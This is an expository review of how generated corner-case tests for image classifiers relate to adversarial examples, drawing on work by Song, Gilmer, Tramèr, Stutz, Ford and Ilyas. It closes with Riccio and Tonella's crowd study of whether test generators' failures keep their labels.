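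Even if the object is on the list, the photograph's label may be wrong, and wrong labels are more common among the recorded failures than in the whole collection. Suppose 200 photographs in a hypothetical collection of 10,000 have the wrong label, and a classifier misclassifies 10% of the other 9,800. The classifier will appear to fail on 980 correctly labeled photographs and nearly all of the 200 wrongly labeled ones. Wrongly labeled photographs make up 2% of the collection but about 17% of the recorded failures.

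A photograph may also show several objects from the list, so that more than one label is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues found this so common that they had graduate students memorise the classes and check the images over several months. Many classifiers also receive only a square cropped from the middle of a photograph, so a dog that is obvious in the full picture may be reduced to a patch of brown fur.

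Photographing a known object does not ensure that people can recognise it in the picture. In ObjectNet, the images that people consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of a class or viewpoints that hid the object's shape. A plate seen exactly from the side, for instance, is little more than a line. The same problem arises in rendering, where the tester knows that the 3D model is a school bus even when the picture shows only a yellow rectangle that nobody else could identify.

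## How corner cases relate to adversarial examples

Hendrycks and colleagues called their misread photographs "natural adversarial examples", although nobody had altered them. Security researchers usually reserve the term "adversarial example" for an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines both a narrow and a broad kind, and the broad kind includes many of the images that software testers call corner cases.

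### Two definitions

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier returns for an image x. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, and o(x) the label that people give to an image in O. The narrow definition also needs a set of test images T, a measure of the distance between two images' pixel values, written ‖x − x′‖, and a small limit ε. An image x in O is a perturbation-based adversarial example if T contains an image x′ such that

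‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)

In words, x is close to a test image that the classifier labels correctly, and people give both images the same label, but the classifier gives x a different label.

The broad definition drops the test image and the distance limit. An image x in O is an unrestricted adversarial example if

f(x) ≠ o(x)

Every perturbation-based example is therefore also an unrestricted one. The table applies both definitions to five images for which a digit classifier returns 4.

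| Image | People see | Perturbation-based | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image of a 9 with faint noise added | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| The same 9 redrawn with a much longer tail | 9 | No: too far from any test image | Yes |
| Unaltered 9 that the classifier misreads | 9 | No: no correctly labelled image nearby | Yes |
| A 9 whose loop has opened into a good 4 | 4 | No | No |
| Smudge | No digit | No | No: not in O |

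A generated corner case that is realistic and a genuine error always meets the broad definition. It is in O because it is realistic, and f(x) can't equal o(x) because no informed person would accept the classifier's output. But an image can meet the definition without being a genuine error, because o gives each image exactly one label. If three of five readers take a scrawl for a 9 and two take it for a 4, a classifier that returns 4 still counts as fooled.

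Song and colleagues found their adversarial examples much as a test generator would. They trained a conditional GAN, picked a random latent vector for a digit such as 5, and adjusted the vector until the classifier returned a different label. The search score penalised moving far from the starting vector and rewarded images that a separate classifier still recognised as a 5. Five online workers then labelled each image, with "N/A" as an option, and the majority vote became its label.

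Of the images made to fool two MNIST classifiers, 86.6% for one and 88.8% for the other still showed the intended digit. In Maryam and colleagues' GAN search on MNIST with the large step, only 44% of images still showed it. The separate classifier may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also combined people's answers using different rules.

Both classifiers came with a mathematical proof of robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each one by at most 0.1 could fool the first classifier on no more than 35.0% of images and the second on no more than 5.8%. The proofs cover only images close to existing ones, so they don't protect against a new image of a familiar class, and Song and colleagues don't claim to have broken them.

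### Who chooses the image

If the same image can count as a corner case and as an adversarial example, the two fields must differ in something other than the image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. A photograph that an intruder holds up to fool a security camera would qualify, but if the same scene passed the camera by chance, misclassifying it would be an ordinary failure.

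How much a rare failure matters depends on who chooses the input. A team testing ordinary function wants to know how often its users will meet a failure, so a failure on one image in a million hardly matters. That one image is enough for an attacker who can find it and submit it repeatedly. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues in a separate passage that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

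Song and colleagues took images that had fooled one robustly trained MNIST network and that people had confirmed as valid, and gave them to other networks. Those networks labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly, so most of the failures were specific to the attacked network rather than due to digits that are hard for classifiers in general.

Corner-case testing and adversarial attacks are more alike in their search methods than in their purposes. DeepXplore follows gradients, as many attacks do, but it also tries to activate new neurons, because a tester wants to find many kinds of failure, while an attacker may need only one. Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish procedures for making images by whether they depend on the defended model. A procedure that doesn't depend on it produces an ordinary collection of images, such as ImageNet-C, and developers can then train on samples from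 it. A generator that searches against the current network doesn't produce such a collection, because retraining the network changes which images the generator finds.

### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit, and look for a real system that fits each rule.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given image, altered so that nobody could notice | None that they found compelling |
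| Content-preserving change | A given image, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A banned visitor disguising his face from cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam with an advertisement inside a picture |
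| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random test image and may change its pixels only within a fixed distance of the original. Few real attackers face such a limit. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping, so someone streaming it can alter the video visibly, and a spammer can design the picture from scratch.

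The usual example of an adversarial input is a stop sign subtly altered to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks signs over.

They attacked the best available MNIST defence to show how little a distance limit may protect. Its developers had trained it against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. One attack changed only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's stroke, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Another used no knowledge of the network. It drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

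An even simpler method, the test set attack, is to submit ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. ImageNet-A was built in essentially this way, using photographs from the internet. Many defences against pixel changes make this attack easier because they make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much weight ordinary errors deserve, and proposes weighting the two kinds of accuracy by how often the developers expect an attack. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Corner-case tests involve a similar estimate of how often fog or an odd pose will occur, but weather, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to the classifier's weaknesses.

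### The bird-or-bicycle contest

If attackers can submit any image, there must be rules for which images are valid. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out detailed rules for a contest on a deliberately easy task. Every valid image shows either a bird or a bicycle, and a model may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The model must never mistake one for the other on a valid image.

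Attackers would see the model's code and weights and could submit any image they liked. At least three human judges would examine each image. An attack would succeed only if every judge was sure that the image showed one class and not the other, and expected every other judge to agree. The object would also have to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. It would have to be a real object rather than a toy or a drawing, although photorealistic renderings would be acceptable.

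Models could abstain, so they were not penalised for declining to label a smudge or a strange picture. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required them to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. The first model to withstand 90 days of attacks would win half of the prize money, and attackers who broke other models would share the rest. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they thought an image was ambiguous.

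These rules resolve most of the doubts about labels that affect test generators. Since every judge has to agree, a 9 that has turned into a 4 can't count as a misclassified 9, and an ambiguous image can't count at all. But the rules also exclude many corner cases. For example, a bird half hidden by a branch is a fair test of a wildlife camera, and people may recognise it at once, but it wouldn't be allowed in the contest. Surviving 90 days would therefore show that a model makes no confident mistakes that attackers can find on clear images, but it wouldn't show that the model copes with difficult ones.

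The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. The full contest would begin once researchers had conclusively beaten these attacks. Brown and colleagues also showed why testing against fixed attacks is not enough. They stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the input and rounding the model's scores to 0 or 1, which made the model no better at recognising birds. The noise kept moving the border between the classes, which one attack works by following, and the rounding hid the small changes in score that the other relies on. Their 2018 paper contains no results from the contest, so it is useful for its rules.

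### Can a small pixel distance guarantee the label?

Human judges are slow. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers first adopted a distance limit so that an altered image could keep its label without a human check. They use several measures of distance:

- ℓ₀ is the number of pixels that differ.
- ℓ₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- ℓ∞ is the largest difference in any single pixel.

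Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether such limits preserve the label. They looked for the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example: a small change that alters what people see while the classifier's answer stays the same. With x* as the altered image and people able to give it a label,

f(x*) = f(x), o(x*) ≠ o(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

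An invariance adversarial example is an input that has been changed enough to alter its correct label, but the classifier's prediction stays the same. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned an image of a 3 into a 5, and networks trained to ignore small changes still classified it as a 3.

To make such images automatically, they took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that image as far as the limit permitted. For ℓ₀, they divided the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and tried changing only some of them. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

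| Change to the digit | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels (ℓ₀, about 26 on average when successful) | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The results for a limit of 0.4 are less surprising given how much change that limit allows. A white stroke has the value 1 and the black background 0. Lowering the stroke to 0.6 and raising the background to 0.4 leaves a contrast of only 0.2. A limit of 0.5 would allow the whole image to become the same grey.

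Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier proven to keep the right answer for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, and that answer is wrong if the change has turned the digit into a different one.

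Training for robustness made these errors more common. On the images with a few changed pixels and a new label, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five networks designed for robustness agreed 27% to 58% of the time. The effect appeared even in networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1.

Most of the test generators described above cannot find these errors, because they record an image only when the classifier's output changes. If robustness is scored against the seed's label, the error counts as a success, and a classifier that correctly reads the new 5 is scored as wrong. To catch such errors, a tester has to alter images in ways meant to change their label and check that the classifier's output changes to the new label.

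Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always places two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes is as hard as solving the whole classification task. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

Their main experiment uses only MNIST, the one dataset on which networks were robust enough to large changes for the effect to show, but they argue that the problem extends to photographs. In one ImageNet picture, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. They then added random noise with the same ℓ₂ distance to another copy, in which the goldfinch is still easy to see. Most of the automatic attempts at 0.3 per pixel also left the digit's label unchanged. A small distance is therefore evidence that the label has survived, and a smaller distance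 is stronger evidence, but neither guarantees it unless people have checked images at the chosen limit.

### Adversarial examples that stay in-distribution

A tester can also limit the search to images that resemble the training data. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) compares adversarial examples found this way with ordinary ones. It describes realistic images as lying on a manifold, a thin surface within the much larger space of all possible pixel arrays. Moving along the surface might tilt a letter or thicken its strokes, while leaving it produces patterns that the data would never contain.

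"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" introduces a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, slants, scales and rotates. The images this program can produce form a surface that is known exactly. The paper attacks classifiers with ordinary pixel changes, then searches for the image on the surface closest to each altered image. This was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved straight off the surface instead of along it.

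The finding puts the definitions of validity in conflict. People still read a 5 with faint noise as a 5, so it passes the human test. It is invalid under the in-distribution definition, so a tester who applied that definition strictly would discard adversarial examples, the best-known kind of classifier failure.

Stutz and colleagues also searched along the surface, by changing the latent vector of a generative model trained on one class at a time. For an image x̃ that started with label y, they require

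f(x̃) ≠ y and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

where p is the true probability of each label for that image. The second condition rules out images that have really become another letter. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and involved meaningful changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and attacks along the surface succeeded less often, but attacks with ordinary pixel changes succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that in-distribution adversarial examples are ordinary errors that a search finds faster than random testing would. Many of the failures found by latent-space generators should be errors of this kind, and more varied training data would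 plausibly reduce them.

The evidence is strongest for the artificial letters, where the researchers knew the true labels. On real datasets, nobody knows p, so they relied on the class-specific models to preserve the label. This is less reliable than asking people, especially since most images from Maryam and colleagues' searches did not keep their class. The link between the two kinds of error was also less clear for clothing, which the generative models reproduced less well.

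### The link with errors in random noise

Ordinary adversarial examples may be unrelated to a classifier's errors on clean test images, but they are closely related to its errors on noisy ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a classifier whose border between right and wrong answers is flat. If random noise with spread σ in each pixel value makes this classifier fail on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

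d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though random noise causes an error only once in 100 tries. This is because random noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once, most of which make no difference to the classification, while an attack moves it only towards the error.

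Ford and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to the formula, even though a neural network's border isn't flat. In one example, noise made an ImageNet network call a panda a miniature poodle once in 1,000 tries. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024, so the prediction is only a rough guide to the nearest error of any kind.

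Small adversarial changes thus lead to the nearest errors in a large set, and random noise leads to others in the same set. Training on noisy images made the networks somewhat harder to attack, and training on adversarial examples prevented many errors on noisy images. Several defences that other researchers had already broken did not reduce errors on noisy images, so testing with noise is an easy way to expose a false claim of robustness.

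The link between corner cases and adversarial examples doesn't extend to every corner case. Adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and also lowered its accuracy on images with fog. One CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images labelled only 77.5% of new images correctly when they had noise in the same range of strengths, so errors on noisy images are hard to remove even with such training.

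Ford and colleagues also found a failure that nobody had designed. An Inception network trained on noisy images correctly labelled 57% of severely noisy ImageNet pictures when the researchers added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published ImageNet-C files with the same noise. The only difference was the files' JPEG compression, which people can hardly see. In one case, compression changed the network's label from space shuttle, given with 99% confidence, to submarine. Barely visible changes can therefore cause failures without an attacker, and some ImageNet-C scores measure the effect of compression as well as that of the named corruption.

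These results agree with those of Stutz and colleagues. Random noise, like an ordinary adversarial attack, moves an image off the surface of realistic images, so a network can become more accurate on clean images without becoming more accurate on noisy or attacked ones.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Geometry explains how close the errors are, but not what the network responds to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often responds to real patterns in the data that help to predict the label but that people can't see. They call any number computed from an image a feature, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature φ is useful if

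average of y · φ(x) ≥ ρ, with ρ above zero

where y is the correct label. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of the lowest y · φ(x + δ) ≥ γ, with γ above zero

In an invented example, a faint texture averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 without visibly changing the image. The texture helps classify ordinary photographs, but the attacker can raise a typical dog's value to 0.2, which indicates a cat. An outline feature that averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs would still indicate the correct animal after the same shift. Standard training rewards a network for using both features because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

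To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they changed an image of a dog slightly so that a network classified it as "cat", then labelled it "cat". They did this throughout the dataset and trained a new network on the results. A person who learned from these pictures would call dogs cats, but the new network achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The faint changes must have carried information that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

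This makes it harder to describe an adversarial failure as random, but the failure is still a genuine error. When people define the task, a dog with a faint cat texture is still a dog, and the texture is no longer evidence of a cat because someone put it there. The error comes partly from the training goal, so collecting more images of the same kind may not remove it. Developers would have to restrict which patterns the network uses, for example by training it on adversarial examples.

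The case is less clear when the correct labels come from a measurement instead of human sight. If biopsies supply the labels for a set of medical scans, a pattern that no radiologist can see might be legitimate evidence of disease, so a classifier that uses it isn't wrong just because the pattern is invisible. If an attacker adds the pattern to a healthy patient's scan and the classifier predicts disease, the prediction is still an error because the patient is healthy.

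Later papers question how strange and how useful these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard for usefulness, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network could learn good general representations of images from them alone. Both objections leave doubt about whether a network has found a valid alternative way to recognise images, but neither revives the idea that the failures are random.

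Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a way to tell the two kinds apart. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their outputs. If an altered image also changes the copies' answer, it has probably used a pattern in the data, which all the networks learned. If only the attacked network changes its answer, the failure is an "adversarial bug", a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Their score is

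score = change in the copies' output / typical difference between the two classes

The change is the gap between the copies' outputs for the original image and the altered one. The typical difference is the average gap between their outputs for unaltered images of the original class and those of the new class. A score near 0 indicates a bug, and a score of 1 means that the change is as large as the typical difference between the two classes.

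Flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recolouring the image affects the two kinds differently. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples designed not to fool the copies went back to the original label 85.7% of the time. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, weak attacks relied on bugs in a sizeable share of cases, and stronger ones mostly used features. Adversarial training protected well against bugs but failed once the permitted change was large enough to alter the features.

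Crawford and colleagues also repeated another experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove non-robust features from a training set and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. In the repeat, accuracy was only 2.0% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the processed images still contained non-robust features.

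A tester could apply the same comparison to generated corner cases. If a failure disappears after a small crop or in a retrained copy, it is still an error, but repairing that one image would probably achieve little, because the next version of the network will fail on other images. A failure that every copy repeats is a better reason to change the training data or the training method. Crawford and colleagues warn that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of failure, and that the test may not work when networks vary greatly between training runs.

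## What people say about generated failures

A repeated failure is a good reason to change a classifier's training only if people can see a right answer that the classifier missed. Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge failures from five test generators. They say theirs was the first study to check the assumption behind these generators that an altered image keeps its seed's label.

### How the study worked

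The five generators cover the main approaches described earlier. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, DeepJanus redraws outlines, and SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside a generative model. Riccio and Tonella ran each one with the settings its developers recommended. They modified DeepXplore to look for failures of a single classifier instead of disagreements among several.

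Each generator produced 100 failures on MNIST and 100 on SVHN. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 on ImageNet, for a total of 1,080 images. The researchers did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet because they found no usable outline description for complex photographs. The expected label was always 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and "pizza" for ImageNet. The generators had no time limit, so the results concern the quality of the failures, not the time needed to find them.

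The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and all had approval rates above 95%. Two people answered each of the 110 surveys. Every survey mixed images from all the generators and included one question with an obvious answer. The researchers accepted a survey only if the person got that question right.

Two people judged each image. For dig

images, they picked a digit or rejected the image. For ImageNet, they chose among pizza, the classifier's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. An image counted as valid if both people placed it within the task and as invalid if both rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest.

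### From 1,080 failures to 537

The table shows what happened to the images at each step. The percentages in the "Valid" column are shares of the images on which the judges agreed, and those in the last column are shares of the valid images.

| Task | Generator | Failures | Judges agreed | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 100 | 93 | 75 (81%) | 69 (92%) |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 99 (100%) | 98 (99%) |
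| MNIST | SINVAD | 100 | 96 | 96 (100%) | 56 (58%) |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 94 | 93 (99%) | 50 (54%) |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100 | 96 | 96 (100%) | 89 (93%) |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 (76%) | 41 (79%) |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 (96%) | 35 (50%) |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100 | 74 | 67 (91%) | 6 (9%) |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 (81%) | 28 (46%) |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 (61%) | 4 (9%) |
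| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 17 (94%) |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 20 (100%) | 19 (95%) |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 20 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 5 (83%) |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 20 | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |

Riccio and Tonella give only percentages for the last column, so the counts shown there are calculated from those percentages. (They also print 77% and 90% where the counts give 76% and 91%.) For SINVAD on SVHN, the judges agreed on 74 of the 100 failures and called 67 of those valid. Of the 67, 9% kept their label, which is about 6 images (0.09 × 67). For DLFuzz on MNIST, 99 images were valid and 99% of them kept their label, which is about 98.

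Across all tasks, the judges agreed on 914 of the 1,080 failures. They found 819 valid, and 537 of these still showed the expected class. A tester who relied on the generators' logs would count about twice as many failures as the judges confirmed.

SINVAD's results on SVHN also show that a validity check alone is not enough. SINVAD had the second-highest share of valid images on that task, but removing only the invalid ones would have left 67 failures, 61 of which people had not confirmed as fives.

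### What the classifier did when the label changed

If a 5 has turned into a convincing 6, a classifier that returns 6 is right. If people now read the image as an 8, the classifier has mistaken an 8 for a 6. In both cases, the generator's log would record a 5 mistaken for a 6.

Riccio and Tonella show a house number generated by SINVAD that people read as a 1. They do not report how often the classifier's answers matched what people saw in such images. The six confirmed failures are therefore a minimum for the number of genuine errors among the 67 valid images.

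At least for digits, the surveys collected enough information to determine whether a failure is a genuine error, because people chose from all ten digits. A tester could ignore the seed's label and count an error only when the classifier's output differs from the digit that both judges chose. Developers could also add the changed images to the training data with the labels people gave them.

The count of kept labels is also uncertain because Riccio and Tonella don't explain how they counted images that both judges called valid but read as different digits, such as a 5 and a 6. They probably counted these as lost labels, since all their percentages match a whole number of images out of the full valid group. If so, some of the 61 SINVAD images may be doubtful fives rather than clear examples of another digit.

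### The same generator on different tasks

DeepJanus kept the label in 89 of 100 failures on MNIST but only four on SVHN. Redrawing an outline works well for a white digit centred on black, but a house number may have a patterned background and parts of neighbouring digits in the frame. Riccio and Tonella attribute the poor SVHN result to the lack of a good description of such images.

DLFuzz did worse on SVHN too, with 35 confirmed failures against 98 on MNIST. Its developers had found that none of the images they generated from MNIST and ImageNet seeds had changed class. The crowd workers largely confirmed this for both datasets, but it did not hold for SVHN, which the developers hadn't used.

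SINVAD and Feature Perturbations used the same image model, BigGAN, for ImageNet, so the gap between 5 and 20 confirmed failures is more likely due to differences in how they search. Feature Perturbations keeps the values inside the image model within the range seen in training. SINVAD does not, and Riccio and Tonella think this is probably why its images were harder to recognise. Limiting the values doesn't fully solve the problem, since nearly half of the valid MNIST images from Feature Perturbations still didn't preserve their label.

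### How reliable is a pair of judges?

Requiring both judges to agree removes many careless answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each judge independently rejects a readable digit by mistake 10% of the time. Both judges then accept the digit 81% of the time, both reject it 1% of the time, and they disagree 18% of the time. Discarding the disagreements removes 18% of the readable digits, but 81 of every 82 verdicts on those that remain are correct.

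Other parts of the design also help. The judges had no stake in any generator's success, and the list of ten digits gave no hint that the expected answer was 5. Each survey mixed images from all the generators, so an unusually strict judge affected all of them.

However, the judges were less consistent than the raw agreement suggests. On SVHN, they agreed about validity on 366 of 500 images, or 73.2%. But 72.6% of all their answers accepted the image, and two people who accepted images at random at that rate would agree 0.726² + 0.274² = 60.2% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

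kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.732 − 0.602) / (1 − 0.602) ≈ 0.33 for SVHN. The same formula gives 0.61 for MNIST and 0.47 for ImageNet. The SVHN value is close to the 0.336 that Weissl and colleagues measured for a different question about ImageNet images. At this level, a verdict on a single house number is uncertain, but a percentage over 100 images is much steadier.

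Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every image, and the study has no good way to detect one. Riccio and Tonella report no human judgements of unaltered SVHN photographs. DLFuzz makes small changes, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. Some of those may have been hard to read before DLFuzz altered them. If, hypothetically, people gave only 70% of the unaltered photographs their official label, DLFuzz would account for only 20 of the 50 percentage points lost. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of small pixel changes by including unaltered digits, none of which received a new label.

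Original images that were already hard to label are a less convincing explanation for SINVAD's 9%, because DLFuzz's images came from the same dataset and kept their label more than five times as often.

Crowd workers also need screening. In a second survey by Weissl and colleagues, about the quality of images made with different settings, only 71.6% of the responses were valid. A question with an obvious answer screens out people who click at random, but not those who look carefully at the easy image and hurry through the difficult ones.

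Digits and pizzas suit this kind of study because almost anyone can recognise them. For medical scans or similar dog breeds, two crowd workers could agree and both be wrong, so a tester would need judges who know the subject.

### What the discarded images could change

The judges disagreed about the validity of 166 images, 134 of them from SVHN. These are likely to be the hardest images to judge, so leaving them out makes the remaining set look clearer than the generators' full output. For SINVAD on ImageNet, the judges disagreed about 10 of the 20 images. The reported validity of 60% means that six of the other ten were judged valid, so the true share for all 20 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

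The same reasoning gives limits on the number of failures that kept their label. The lower figure in each range below applies if none of the discarded images kept their label, and the upper figure applies if all of them did.

| Generator | MNIST (of 100) | SVHN (of 100) | ImageNet (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 98–99 | 35–62 | 19 |
| DeepJanus | 89–93 | 4–28 | not run |
| DeepXplore | 69–76 | 41–73 | 17 |
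| SINVAD | 56–60 | 6–32 | 5–15 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50–56 | 28–53 | 20 |

The upper figures are generous, because one of the two judges had rejected every discarded image. Even by these figures, SINVAD has at most 32 confirmed failures on SVHN, fewer than the minimum for DeepXplore or DLFuzz. The discarded images could not change the order of the first three generators on MNIST. The order of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations on SVHN is less certain, because their ranges overlap.

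More judges would make such disputes easier to interpret. Weissl and colleagues collected about ten opinions on each image, which lets a tester distinguish an image that divides people evenly from one that a single person misread. With only two opinions, a tester can't tell these cases apart.

### One digit and one food

Riccio and Tonella used a single expected label for each task to limit computation. A 5 can turn into a 6 if its lower curve closes, while a 1 or a 0 would have to change in other ways, so the results for fives may not hold for other digits. Pizza may also be an easy class to preserve, because a pizza with its toppings rearranged is still a pizza. In Maryam and colleagues' benchmark of generative models, 86% of the diffusion model's valid pizzas kept their label with the large step, but only 56% of its valid teddy bears did.

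With only 20 images per generator, the better ImageNet scores of 17, 19 and 20 also don't establish which of the three generators is best. A generator that kept the label 86% of the time would still score 20 out of 20 in about one run in 20.

The four answers offered for ImageNet also made the task easier. They named only pizza and one other class, so a person who saw something round and blurred could choose pizza even if they couldn't have named it unprompted. This could have raised the share of pizzas that kept their label, though by how much is unknown.

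### Later and larger studies

Maryam and colleagues' benchmark used the same rule for pairs of judges and involved 364 people. Its validity percentages look much lower than Riccio and Tonella's, partly because Maryam and colleagues divide by all the failures, including the disputed ones. Calculated that way, SINVAD's validity on SVHN drops from 91% to 67%.

The two studies are easier to compare when every failure is counted, so the table gives the share of all failures in each study that were valid and kept their label. The benchmark figures are for the large step.

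| Search | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| SINVAD, using a VAE | 56% | 6% |
| VAE in the benchmark | 36% | 12% |
| Feature Perturbations, using a GAN | 50% | 28% |
| GAN in the benchmark | 44% | 18% |

The figures differ, as the searches and classifiers did, but the pattern is the same. Searching a latent space often changes a handwritten digit into something else, and changes house numbers more often. This is good evidence for Riccio and Tonella's most surprising result.

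Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the ImageNet part on a larger scale in *DeepNaqqal* (2026). They generated 480 new failures with "pizza" as the expected label, 120 from each of the four generators, and recruited 96 new judges for 48 surveys. The judges now chose from 11 answers, including pizza and the eight wrong classes that the classifier had returned most often. For MNIST and SVHN, they reused the original judgements, so the paper adds no evidence about digits.

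The new surveys were meant to train and test software that predicts validity, and the researchers do not list the human verdicts for each generator. They do state that some generators produced only valid images, and for ImageNet these were DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations. Both had perfect validity with 20 images and therefore still had it with 120, apart from any images on which the judges disagreed.

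SINVAD again produced invalid images. Three of the programs in the comparison match the human verdicts on exactly 77.3% of its images. This would happen if all three accepted every image and people found 77.3% of them valid. If so, the original figure of 60%, based on ten images, was somewhat too low, but SINVAD still had the lowest share of valid ImageNet images of the four.

For the new surveys, Maryam and colleagues report whether the images were valid, but not whether they kept their intended labels. They also used pizza again, so nobody has tested whether three of the four generators preserve other ImageNet classes equally well. For the fourth, Feature Perturbations, people in earlier experiments by Dunn and colleagues found that about 80% of the images still showed the intended class.

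These studies are not fully independent. Riccio is an author of the original study, the benchmark, the 2026 extension and the paper by Weissl and colleagues. The first three share most of their procedure, so a fault in the wording of the questions or the choice of website could affect all three. Evaluations of individual generators have also begun to include human checks. *XMutant* (2025), for example, used questionnaires to assess both validity and label preservation.

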